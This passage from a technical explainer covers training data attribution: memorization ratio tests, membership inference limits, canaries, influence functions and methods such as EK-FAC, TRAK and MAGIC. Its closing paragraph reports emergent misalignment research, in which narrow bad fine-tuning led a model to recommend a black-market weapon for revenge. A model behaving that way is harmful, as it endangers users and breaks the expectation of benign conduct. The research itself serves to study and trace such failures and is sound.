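P(s | p) is the probability that the model produces the ending after its true beginning. P(s) is the average probability of the same ending after 5,000 other beginnings drawn at random from the training data. The threshold m excludes passages that the model would hardly ever produce. The value of n was set using stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", which any language model can predict.

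Suppose the training data contain the sentence "The murder was committed by John Doe", and the model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.06 after the first five words. If the name has an average probability of 0.02 after random beginnings, the ratio is 3. With n set at 10, the sentence does not count as memorized, although it was in the data. Now replace John Doe with an obscure name that has the same 0.06 here but averages 0.00002 elsewhere. The ratio is 3,000, so the model must have linked this name to this beginning. (These numbers are invented, but real scores varied as widely. "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor" scored 3.0, while "Autonomie Club" after "misguided members of the" scored 3,358.)

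In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55 and 90 per cent of the passages that earlier methods would have classified as memorized failed the ratio test. So did about 40 per cent of a set in which each complete passage occurred only once in the training data. Across 50 passages, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, which is reasonably strong for a measure that takes much less computation. The test requires token probabilities and a sample of the training text, and Tiwari and colleagues have not validated it on models that were further trained as chatbots.

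However, a low ratio doesn't rule out the training data as the source. An ending may be common because the data contain it often, and Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that exposure raises both the numerator and the denominator. If extremist posts repeat a slogan often enough, it could count as "common" even though the model learned it from those posts.

### Why membership inference falls short of proof

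Membership inference, which tests whether an item was in the training data, can work even when the model doesn't reproduce the item. It usually relies on the model predicting the item unusually well. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued that researchers should judge these tests by how many members they identify while wrongly flagging at most about one in a thousand non-members. Most earlier tests did badly by that standard.

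Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can establish the false-positive rate for a commercial model. This rate is the probability that a model trained without the item would look as though it had trained on it. Measuring it requires training many models without the item, which takes the developer's data and training procedure, and a great deal of money.

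As a substitute, some researchers run the test on articles published after the developer stopped collecting data, which the model cannot have trained on. But newer articles mention newer events, so the older ones may be easier for the model to predict for that reason alone. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem, but it works only for that narrow period, and official cutoff dates are sometimes wrong.

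Others compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how this can mislead. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne, and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter. Anyone relying on the test would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on the books. Similarly, some authors who sued OpenAI offered as evidence that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but it might have learned to do so from web pages about the books.

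Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag items that merely resemble a training item. They imagine an auditor presenting such a result in court and the accused company discrediting it by showing how often this happens. They concluded that the tests could identify a memorized group, but not reliably which member of it was in the training data. That may still be a useful lead for an investigator interested in a whole category.

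The method in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) limits the expected share of errors among the items a test flags, which helps when someone is screening many items. It doesn't fully answer the objection from Zhang, Das and colleagues, which concerns one fixed item and all the models a developer might have trained without it.

They do accept some other kinds of proof. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number, called a canary, to each article. Later, it checks how well the model predicts the real number compared with the alternatives. If the model never trained on the number, the real one is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so

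false-positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of alternatives and k the lowest rank that counts as a positive result. Finding the real number among the top 10 of 1,000 would happen by chance at most 1 per cent of the time. Nobody has to train another model. The bound holds only if the choice was random and had no effect on the rest of the web, which is true of a hidden number but not of Harry Potter's name. A watermark works similarly, by using a random key to favour certain words throughout a text. Either way, the publisher has to act before the developer collects the data.

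Without such preparation, the best proof is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. Zhang, Das and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. With 100 prompts and 10 million continuations (invented numbers), it would be about 1 in 100,000. This estimate assumes that a model never trained on the passage would be about equally likely to produce any of the continuations. Near-copies break that assumption, as the retraining experiment showed. A word-for-word match is therefore strong evidence that the developer trained the model on the passage or something very close to it, but not that the developer used one particular copy.

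### What a match or a failed search supports

If a model's output matches a known text or image, we can infer that the item was in the training data when the match is long and hard to predict, and the prompt was ordinary and did not supply the content. The data may have contained a close copy of the item or a quotation from it in another document, rather than the original. Matches of short phrases, templates and famous names do not support the inference. An investigator who has the training data can search it for the item directly.

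A match in the training data does not by itself prove that the matching item caused the output. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted passages that the original model had completed, and a model trained without the exact copies still completed up to 40 per cent of them. It failed to complete the other 60 per cent or more, so for long verbatim text, presence in the data is a reasonable guide to cause, and a better one if the suspected cause includes near-copies. This does not apply to a new picture or paragraph that only belongs to the same category as some training examples. In that case, the investigator needs a model trained without those examples, or at least an estimate of what it would do.

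A search that finds no match shows that the training data lacked direct examples only if it covered all the data, including captions and any fine-tuning sets, and could recognize altered copies. Exact text search can miss a copy if someone has just renamed variables or changed the capitalization. Searching a public web collection cannot show that a company's private dataset lacks something.

Even if the training data truly contains no match, the model may not have recombined harmless examples, because the content may have come from later fine-tuning, the prompt or a ready-made component. An investigator can conclude that the model recombined harmless examples after ruling out these sources and showing that the permitted data contained the necessary parts in enough different combinations.

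## How do influence functions estimate which examples mattered?

Removing an example and retraining the model shows directly whether the model needed it, but doing this for every suspect example takes far too much compute. An influence function estimates the result without retraining, using a formula for how the model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians devised influence functions in the 1970s for simple models, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. They belong to training data attribution, a family of methods that score training examples by their contribution to a model's behaviour.

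### From one example to the output

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive the formula by changing the weight of a single example. Training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss as low as possible. The loss L(z, θ) measures the model's error on an example z. With N examples, the average is

J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

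Now add a small multiple ε of one example's loss and find the best weights again:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original model. At ε = −1/N the added term cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as removing z.

Working out how far the weights move takes two quantities from calculus. The gradient of a function, written ∇, is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the function rises as that weight increases. At the minimum of J the gradient is zero, because the pulls of the different examples balance. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes, so it describes curvature. If J curves steeply around its minimum, a small move restores the balance after z's weight changes. If J is nearly flat, the weights have to move much further. The formula therefore divides by the curvature, which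 for many weights means multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian:

shift in θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Finally, let f be the output we want to explain, such as the loss on a particular sentence. Multiplying each weight's shift by f's gradient for that weight, and adding up the results, gives the change in f. Setting ε = −1/N gives

change in f from removing z ≈ (1/N) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This is a straight-line approximation: it takes the slope at ε = 0 and extends it to −1/N.

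### A model with one weight

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model is a single number θ, and the loss on each example x is ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient of an example's loss is θ − x, which is −6 for the number 10, and the Hessian is 1. Dividing the gradient by the Hessian and by the number of examples gives the estimated shift in θ from removing 10, which is −6/(1 × 4) = −1.5. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

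| Example removed | Gradient at θ = 4 | Estimated shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −6 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

The estimates rank the examples correctly, but each is only three-quarters of the true shift. The formula uses the curvature from all four examples, and removing one takes away a quarter of it. Dividing each estimate by 1 − ¼ corrects the error. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from a formula with a similar correction but drops it because it had little effect on the estimates. In a dataset of a million examples, one example usually contributes very little of the curvature.

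To estimate how this shift affects an output, let f be the model's loss on a new number, 9. The gradient of f is 4 − 9 = −5, so the estimated change in loss from removing 10 is −5 × −1.5 = +7.5. (The true rise is 12.) Since the loss would rise without 10, that example helped the model predict 9. If f is instead the loss on the number 2, the gradient is 4 − 2 = 2 and the estimated change is 2 × −1.5 = −3, so the same example made that prediction worse. An example's influence score therefore depends on which output is being measured.

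### Why redundant examples score too low

Adding a second 10 to the data raises the mean to 5.2. The estimated shift from removing one of the 10s is −0.96, and the true shift is −1.2. Removing both would lower the mean to 2, a shift of −3.2. Most attribution methods score a group by adding up its members' scores, which here gives −1.92, or 60 per cent of the true effect.

The shortfall grows with the number of copies. With 27 copies of 10, the mean is 9.2. Each copy scores about −0.027, for a total of −0.72, but removing them all would lower the mean by 7.2, ten times as much. Each copy has a small gradient because the other copies already keep the model close to 10, and would still do so if that one were removed.

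Each of the 500 pictures of children in glasses could score near zero for this reason, so low scores for individual examples are weak evidence of recombination.

In neural networks, removing many examples at once also makes the straight-line approximation less accurate. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that this error grew sharply as they removed a larger share of the data. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) instead reweights all members of a group together and checks its estimates against the full response, without the straight-line approximation.

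### Shortcuts for large models

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion times a billion entries, so it is too large to store or invert. An older workaround approximates the inverse in up to thousands of steps, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient. To save work, a program computes the product of f's gradient and the inverse Hessian only once for each output, then multiplies it by the gradient of every training example. Most of the remaining shortcuts differ in how they treat the curvature and store the gradients.

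The simplest approach compares the gradients directly, without accounting for curvature. If a step that lowers the loss on a training example would also lower the loss on the output, the example gets a positive score. TracIn makes this comparison at several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and adds up the results to estimate how much the updates on each example changed the loss on the output.

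Ignoring curvature can distort the ranking. Suppose a training example and an output both have the gradient (10, 1), and the curvature is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Without curvature, the score is 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101, almost all of it from the first direction. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 1 + 1 = 2, so both directions contribute equally. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes this correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that broadly disturb the model.

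EK-FAC keeps an approximation of the curvature. It treats the network's layers as independent and assumes that the inputs to a layer are unrelated to the gradients at its outputs. These assumptions reduce each layer's curvature to two small tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have a trillion entries, while the two small ones have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the approximation by measuring how large the gradients are along each of its main directions.

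Grosse and colleagues used this method to calculate influence for language models with up to 52 billion weights. They covered only one type of layer and searched only a fraction of the training text, so they may have missed more influential passages. They also studied only pretraining, so we cannot tell from their scores what a model learned in later fine-tuning.

Other methods save space by multiplying each gradient by a table of random numbers, which compresses millions or billions of entries into a much shorter list while roughly preserving the products between gradients. A developer can store the short lists and reuse them for new outputs. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes TrackStar as combining this compression with a simple substitute for the Hessian, a table of how the compressed gradients vary together. TrackStar also scales the gradients to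 the same length so that examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate. The resulting scores can rank examples, but they no longer estimate how much the output would change.

TRAK also uses random projection, in five steps:

1. Replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its trained weights.
2. Compress the gradients with a random projection.
3. Calculate scores with a standard formula for logistic regression, a simple statistical model.
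4. Average over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest.

Averaging over several models reduces the effect of chance in training. Park, Georgiev and colleagues train each model on a random part of the data to handle duplicates better, since some models then train on one copy without the other.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that compressing a list of d entries to k shrinks the score of a truly influential example by a factor of about d/k, while the scores of unrelated examples may shrink by only the square root of that factor. If the lists become 10,000 times shorter, an influential example's score could shrink 10,000-fold and the unrelated scores only 100-fold. If k is too small, the method can no longer tell influential examples from unrelated ones.

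In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) train a small network to predict gradient-similarity scores directly from the text. Once trained, the network was 18 to 35 times faster than the best gradient method they compared it with, but its accuracy dropped significantly on kinds of data it had not trained on.

### Learning the scores by retraining

Datamodels estimate influence by retraining rather than from gradients. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's output, and fits a linear rule that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. Each example's coefficient is its score. This method measures how retrained models behave, but Park, Georgiev and colleagues note that an accurate rule may require tens or hundreds of thousands of models.

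Datamodels handle small groups of duplicates well. Suppose a model can draw a certain object if its training data contain either of two near-identical pictures. Removing one picture from the full data has no effect. But among models trained on random halves of the data, all those with the first picture succeed, and about half of those without it do. The difference gives each picture a score of about 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full effect. With ten such pictures, any one of them matters only when the other nine are all missing, which happens in about one in 512 random halves. Each then scores about 0.002 and the group about 0.02, although removing all ten would destroy the ability. For a large category, even this compute-intensive method fails unless the researcher also removes the whole category.

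### Differentiating through training

The classical formula uses only the model's final weights, so it cannot account for when the model trained on an example. Unrolled differentiation instead traces how a slight change in the example's weight in the loss would alter each update that includes the example, and how those changes would carry over into later updates.

In the one-weight model, suppose training starts at θ = 0 and moves θ halfway to the mean, 4, at each step. The first step takes θ to 2. Without the pull of the number 10, θ would have reached 0.75, so the response to removing 10 is −1.25. Each later step halves the response so far and adds the effect of removing 10's pull at that step. The response is about −1.6 after two steps and settles at −1.5, the classical estimate, with further training. If training stopped early, this step-by-step calculation and the classical estimate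 can give different answers.

Exact unrolling was long limited to tiny networks because it needs the weights from every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SOURCE, a method that divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. The paper's experiments used six checkpoints, so SOURCE required about six times as much computation as EK-FAC on a single checkpoint. Because the segments can correspond to stages of training, SOURCE can score a pretraining example even after fine-tuning has partly overwritten its effect. An investigator who suspects fine-tuning would need a method like this.

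*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the slope exactly. It works backwards through the training run, loading or recomputing the model's weights at each step, and adds up every way the weight given to an example could affect the output. It relies on a technique that *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) applied to models with up to two billion weights. For each output, the calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

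MAGIC calculates the slope exactly, but the slope only approximates the effect of removing an example. In the one-weight model, MAGIC would also give −1.5 if training ran to the minimum. Its predictions were almost perfect when Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 per cent of the data, but became less accurate as the share removed approached 20 per cent.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which small changes to the weight of an example cause only small changes in the slope. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One remedy is to analyse only the steps after the first few hundred, but the scores then leave out the influence of the earliest data.

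*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed when there are many outputs. One backward pass can process a weighted mixture of outputs and return the same mixture of their scores, so a few well-chosen mixtures are enough to estimate the scores for all of them. For a whole category, it is even simpler to average the outputs into a single f, which takes only one pass but loses the scores for individual outputs.

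| Method | What it estimates | What the investigator needs besides the training data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | How updates on an example changed the output during training | Several checkpoints | A gradient for every example at each checkpoint |
| EK-FAC | How the final model responds to reweighting an example | Final weights | Fitting the curvature, then a gradient for every example |
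| TrackStar | A ranking of examples by a similar response | Final weights | As for EK-FAC, but with shorter, reusable gradients |
| TRAK | The average effect on newly trained models | Several models or checkpoints | Training the models and compressing gradients |
| Datamodels | The average effect across models trained on random parts of the data | The training procedure | Often tens of thousands of training runs |
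| SOURCE | The average effect, given the training schedule | A few checkpoints and the learning rates | EK-FAC's cost times the number of checkpoints |
| MAGIC | The exact slope for one training run | The full training procedure, including data order and random choices | Three to five training runs per output |

All of these methods require the training data, and most also require the weights, so outsiders need the developer's cooperation to apply them to a closed commercial model.

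### What the scores mean in a neural network

The classical derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Both assumptions usually fail for neural networks. Suppose the one-weight model instead had two weights and predicted their sum. Any pair that adds up to 4 would fit equally well, so the loss would be flat along a line of pairs and the Hessian would have no inverse. Developers also stop training before a network reaches a minimum. The loss may then curve downwards in some directions, which can make the formula's answers meaningless.

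The usual remedy replaces H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the model's output as a linear function of its weights and, for standard losses, never has negative curvature. Adding a small number, called the damping, to the curvature in every direction then prevents division by zero. These changes also affect the estimate. In the one-weight model, a damping of 0.5 changes the estimate for removing 10 from −1.5 to −1.

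Bae, Ng and colleagues studied what influence functions estimate after these changes and traced most of the mismatch with retraining to three causes: the formula starts from the trained weights instead of random ones, damping keeps the new weights close to the old ones, and the model had not finished training. When they removed one example, the straight-line approximation and inexact inversion of the curvature mattered much less.

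"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" concluded that influence functions estimate how the output changes when the trained model is adjusted to perform worse on example z, with a penalty for changing its weights or its predictions on the training data, rather than the effect of retraining without z. The paper calls this change the proximal Bregman response function. For five small image networks, influence estimates had correlations of between 0.81 and 0.99 with this response, but between −0.55 and 0.45 with the effects of retraining from scratch.

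A model trained without certain examples might still have learned the same ability another way, for instance by combining permitted examples. Influence functions largely miss that possibility because their estimates stay close to the trained model. Grosse and colleagues likewise expect them to miss large reorganizations of a model during training. A high score is therefore evidence that the current model depends on an example, but not that the model would have lacked the ability without it.

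### Chance in training

Training on identical data can produce different models, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw and studies how removing an example changes the whole distribution of results. In one of the paper's small experiments, removing one example barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs.

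An average across models can hide a similar split in a prohibited category. Suppose every model trained with the suspect examples always produces the content, but when the examples are removed, half of the models always produce it and half never do. The average rate falls from 100 to 50 per cent, although no single model has a rate of 50.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that poor agreement with retraining does not show that influence functions are broken. Removing one example from a large dataset has such a small effect that chance differences between runs can hide it. They prove that, as training continues, the response from unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function, except for a component in directions where the loss is perfectly flat. The proof requires the weights to settle at a local minimum, which need not be the only one, and other technical conditions to hold.

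MAGIC controls for chance by fixing every random choice. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish between asking what an example did to one specific model and asking what it does on average to models trained in the same way. The first question suits a dispute about a released model, and the second suits a general claim about a dataset. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds can answer the second question but not the first.

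### Choosing the output to explain

Researchers most often use the loss on a particular output as f. For a language model, the loss is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. But the probability of a set of dangerous instructions depends on their language, layout and style as well as their content, and the model can learn any of these from an example. A cookbook might score highly because its recipes are also numbered lists.

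Measuring influence on the difference between two outputs removes much of what the outputs share. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies grammar this way, using pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". For each pair, it calculates a margin m, the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. A similar contrast for factual knowledge could compare a correct instruction with one that differs only in a crucial detail. The influence scores would then depend much less on which examples taught the model to write instructions.

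Dai and colleagues could not use the share of pairs the model gets right, because that share stays the same under small changes in the weights and then jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero or undefined. They use a smooth loss instead:

loss = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The gradient of this loss gives each pair a weight of σ(−m), where m is the margin. A pair that the model gets right with a margin of 4 has a weight of about 0.02, while a pair with a margin of −1 has a weight of 0.73. The scores therefore mostly reflect examples that affect the model's weak or mistaken preferences. To trace the source of a firmly established ability, an investigator might do better to use the margin itself instead of the loss.

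If a detector gives only yes-or-no answers, gradient methods also need a smooth substitute for the rate at which a model produces prohibited content, such as the average log-probability of a fixed set of prohibited texts. Their scores then estimate how training examples affect the substitute, not the rate itself. Datamodels can use the measured rate directly.

A third option is to measure a concept inside the model. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the concept, and let f be the strength of the activity in that direction. Sindlinger and colleagues report that in 2026 Kowal and colleagues compared this measure with the usual loss, and found that the loss identified examples related to generic concepts in the text, while the concept-based measure recovered examples of the target trait more directly. The method works only if the direction tracks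 the concept in question. A direction for "chemistry" would lead to chemistry textbooks even if the question was where a model had learned to make a particular poison.

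## Do attribution scores find the right examples?

An attribution method always ranks some examples highest, even if they had nothing to do with the output. To check the top examples, researchers need a case where they already know which examples taught the model something. They can create one by removing the examples and retraining the model. In these tests, high-scoring examples are usually relevant, but many don't belong to the category in question.

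### Testing scores against a known source

Sindlinger and colleagues trained one language model on a whole corpus and another on only the sentences without a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact. They kept the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences seem to have made the difference. For each question, they counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest attribution scores had the property.

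The models were small. They used GPT-2's architecture and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. The table gives the best result among three attribution methods.

| Property | Correct and incorrect versions | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | At most 51% |
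| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | At most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed texts | Warsaw or another city as the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same | 26% |

Of the three attribution methods, a simplified version of EK-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts. Comparing gradients without correcting for curvature did worst throughout. An ordinary keyword search beat all three on reflexives, with a perfect score, and matched the best of them on word order in questions, but it did worse on everything else.

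The test was easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the researchers could rank sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct version and on the incorrect one. Ranking by influence on the correct version alone did not work well enough for reflexives or for words that need a negation. Someone investigating a dangerous answer from a commercial model has the answer, but usually no near-identical harmless version to compare it with.

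### Why facts are hard to trace

To test a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both Warsaw and Poland. Among the sentences ranked in the top ten for the Wikipedia model, only 19 per cent named both entities, while 66 per cent named just one. About 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame the fragments on a step that scales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

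The experiment can't show that the model pieced its facts together from separate mentions. Sentences naming one entity are far more common than sentences naming both, so they have many more chances to reach the top ten. The researchers had also removed sentences that named only one of the two entities if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. When the second model failed a question, the removal of either kind of sentence could have been the cause.

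Retraining was also a noisy test of which facts depended on the removed sentences. The full Wikipedia model got 20.5 per cent of the 3,221 facts right, or about 660, and the filtered model got 17.3 per cent. The filtered model lost 261 facts but gained roughly 160 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between facts. For example, once Warsaw is removed from the data, the model stops giving it as the capital of the Czech Republic and correctly answers Prague. They trained only one pair of models for each corpus, so some of the 261 losses may also be due to interference or chance. No attribution method could find the right sentences for a fact lost for those reasons.

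If few of the top-scoring examples for a prohibited output are prohibited, that is weak evidence of recombination, because the same thing can happen when the model learned from direct examples.

### The assumption that recombination breaks

Sindlinger and colleagues note that their test works only if specific examples give the model the property, and they chose patterns and facts for which this seemed plausible. They acknowledge that a model may instead acquire a property by combining examples, as happens in recombination, and that no filter could then fully isolate the ones responsible. They also kept only the questions that the filtered model failed, which excluded every ability that survived the filtering. Their results therefore show how often the scores find direct examples when the model needed them, but not how the scores rank examples when it didn't.

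Most of the high-scoring grammar sentences that lacked the full pattern still had part of it. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For reflexives, the share of exact matches was significantly higher in models trained on less text, so models trained on more text may have drawn more on related constructions.

### Finding the ingredients

Dai and colleagues looked for these related constructions directly. They call them indirect evidence: training examples that lie outside a category but still help a model learn it. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in five small language models, each trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, and proceeded in four steps for each pattern:

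1. Score every training sentence by its influence on the model's preference for correct sentences.
2. Strike out the direct examples, which they identified with hand-written rules.
3. Remove the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that are left, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus.
4. Retrain from scratch and compare the result with a model trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency.

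Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every pattern in every model. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences that merely shared vocabulary with the test questions had little effect in most cases, so the scores reflected more than shared words. The effect was also specific to each pattern, since removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's lowered it by 0.3.

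Five patterns had enough direct examples for a further comparison. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five models.

| Pattern (correct word first) | Full data | 60,000 random sentences removed | 60,000 indirect removed | 60,000 direct removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The woman/women cleans every public park" | 93 | 93 | 90 | 92 |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer/suffers" | 74 | 77 | 64 | 69 |
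| "A sketch of lights doesn't/don't appear" | 90 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| "Most cashiers are disliked/flirted" | 87 | 87 | 81 | 84 |
| "No man has revealed more than/at least 5 forks" | 75 | 73 | 40 | 71 |

Dai and colleagues removed the most influential indirect sentences but chose which direct ones to remove at random. They removed between 13 and 87 per cent of all the direct examples, depending on the pattern, and the remaining ones could still teach the pattern. The result therefore doesn't mean that indirect examples matter more than direct ones.

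Some of the largest drops are also hard to interpret. For sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", accuracy fell from 55 to 6 per cent, whereas a model that had only lost the ability would guess and score about 50. This model came to strongly favour the wrong version, perhaps because the researchers had removed many sentences that favoured the right one and left those that favoured the wrong one. Dai and colleagues likewise suspect that, where the models had barely learned a pattern, the removal may only have shifted their preferences on the particular test sentences.

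Their procedure is still the closest thing to a method for finding the harmless examples that a model recombines. In the grid of children and glasses, step 2 would remove the pictures of children in glasses, and the highest-scoring pictures left should include adults in glasses and children without them. But Dai and colleagues' models had trained on the direct examples, which also stayed in the data for retraining, so the results show only that indirect examples help a model that also has direct ones.

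To study recombination itself, a researcher would remove the direct examples before training a new model, check that the model still has the ability, and calculate the scores for that model. Patil and colleagues had already done the first part for these 15 patterns in 2024. According to Dai and colleagues, removing all the direct examples generally reduced accuracy only modestly.

The rules that define direct examples can also miss some. Dai and colleagues count "It is not positioned to compete with those products" as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and a plural noun because "products" was not on their word list, even though the sentence contains that pattern. They did not check a sample of the indirect evidence by hand, so nobody knows how much of it is actually direct. A developer with an imperfect filter can also use the ranking to find prohibited examples that the filter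 missed, since the highest-scoring "permitted" examples are a good place to look for them.

### Does the spread of influence reveal the origin?

If a model copied an answer from one document, that document might score far above the rest, whereas recombination might spread small amounts of influence over thousands of documents. An investigator could then tell the two apart by how concentrated the scores are, without deciding which examples count as direct. The evidence for this pattern is mixed, although early studies of large language models seemed to support it.

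Grosse and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models relied on text more abstractly related to their output than smaller models did. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematics. The researchers scored 5 million pretraining documents on 40 questions of each kind, for two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights.

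The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger one's. For mathematics questions, the figures were 7 per cent and zero, even though answers to many of the intermediate steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents instead tended to show how to do that kind of calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, they included program code and textbook formulas for slopes. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, while the models mostly relied on different documents for different factual questions.

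Ruis and colleagues also found that individual documents had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, after adjusting for how much information each answer contained. In the larger model, however, the top documents accounted for a slightly larger share of the total influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, so lower influence per document doesn't necessarily mean that influence is more spread out.

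Both results can be true. In an invented example, a factual answer has a total influence of 100, and its top ten documents account for 20. A calculation has a total of 10, and its top ten account for 3. The top documents have less influence on the calculation, but they make up 30 per cent of its total, compared with 20 per cent for the fact. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may memorize a fact only after training on many documents that contain it, which would spread the influence across them. They also warn that the result for the larger model may be noise. The top document for the mathematical question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

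The shape is a poor test of origin for other reasons as well:

- **Duplicates spread influence out.** As with the 500 pictures of children in glasses, direct examples may each score close to zero.
- **A rare ingredient concentrates it.** An example that appeared only once, like some of those in Zhou, Ma and Ge's experiments with sums, could dominate the ranking for an output that is new as a whole.
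- **A sample may omit the decisive document.** Ruis and colleagues could score only a small part of the pretraining data. They consider, but think unlikely, the possibility that mathematics depends on rare documents that their sample missed.
- **The method affects the shape.** TRAK sets small scores to zero, and scaling gradients to the same length promotes short texts.

An earlier study, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), found that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept. One would expect the same result for any category with many examples, whether or not the model learned it directly.

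An investigator can also count how many of the top-ranked examples are direct. To do this, the investigator must define "direct", and the count depends heavily on where the ranking is cut off, as Dai and colleagues' figures show.

| Pattern | Direct examples in the whole corpus | In the top 100 | In the top 10,000 | In the top 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There aren't many lights darkening" | 1.2% | 90% | 31% | 15% |
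| "Those banks had not ever lied" | 0.5% | 68% | 14% | 6% |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | 18% | 71% | 42% | 34% |
| "No man has revealed more than 5 forks" | 7% | 9% | 20% | 16% |
| "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" | 0.01% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The first pattern could be used to argue for direct exposure by citing the top 100, or for recombination by citing the top 60,000. The last pattern has so few direct examples that they could make up only a small share of any long list, however much each one mattered. To interpret such a share, an investigator would need to compare it with the share for a similar category in models whose training data are known to include, or to lack, direct examples.

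### Scoring a concept instead of a text

Scoring training examples by their influence on a concept inside the model should filter out those that merely resemble the output's wording. *Concept-TRAK* applies this idea to image generators, and *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) tests it on language models.

Kowal and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model behave maliciously in general. One of their fine-tuned models answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon from the black market, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. The training examples that ordinary influence functions ranked highest for this answer were about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the researchers instead measured influence on an "evil" direction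 in the model's activations, the top examples were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and came mostly from the malicious half of the training data.

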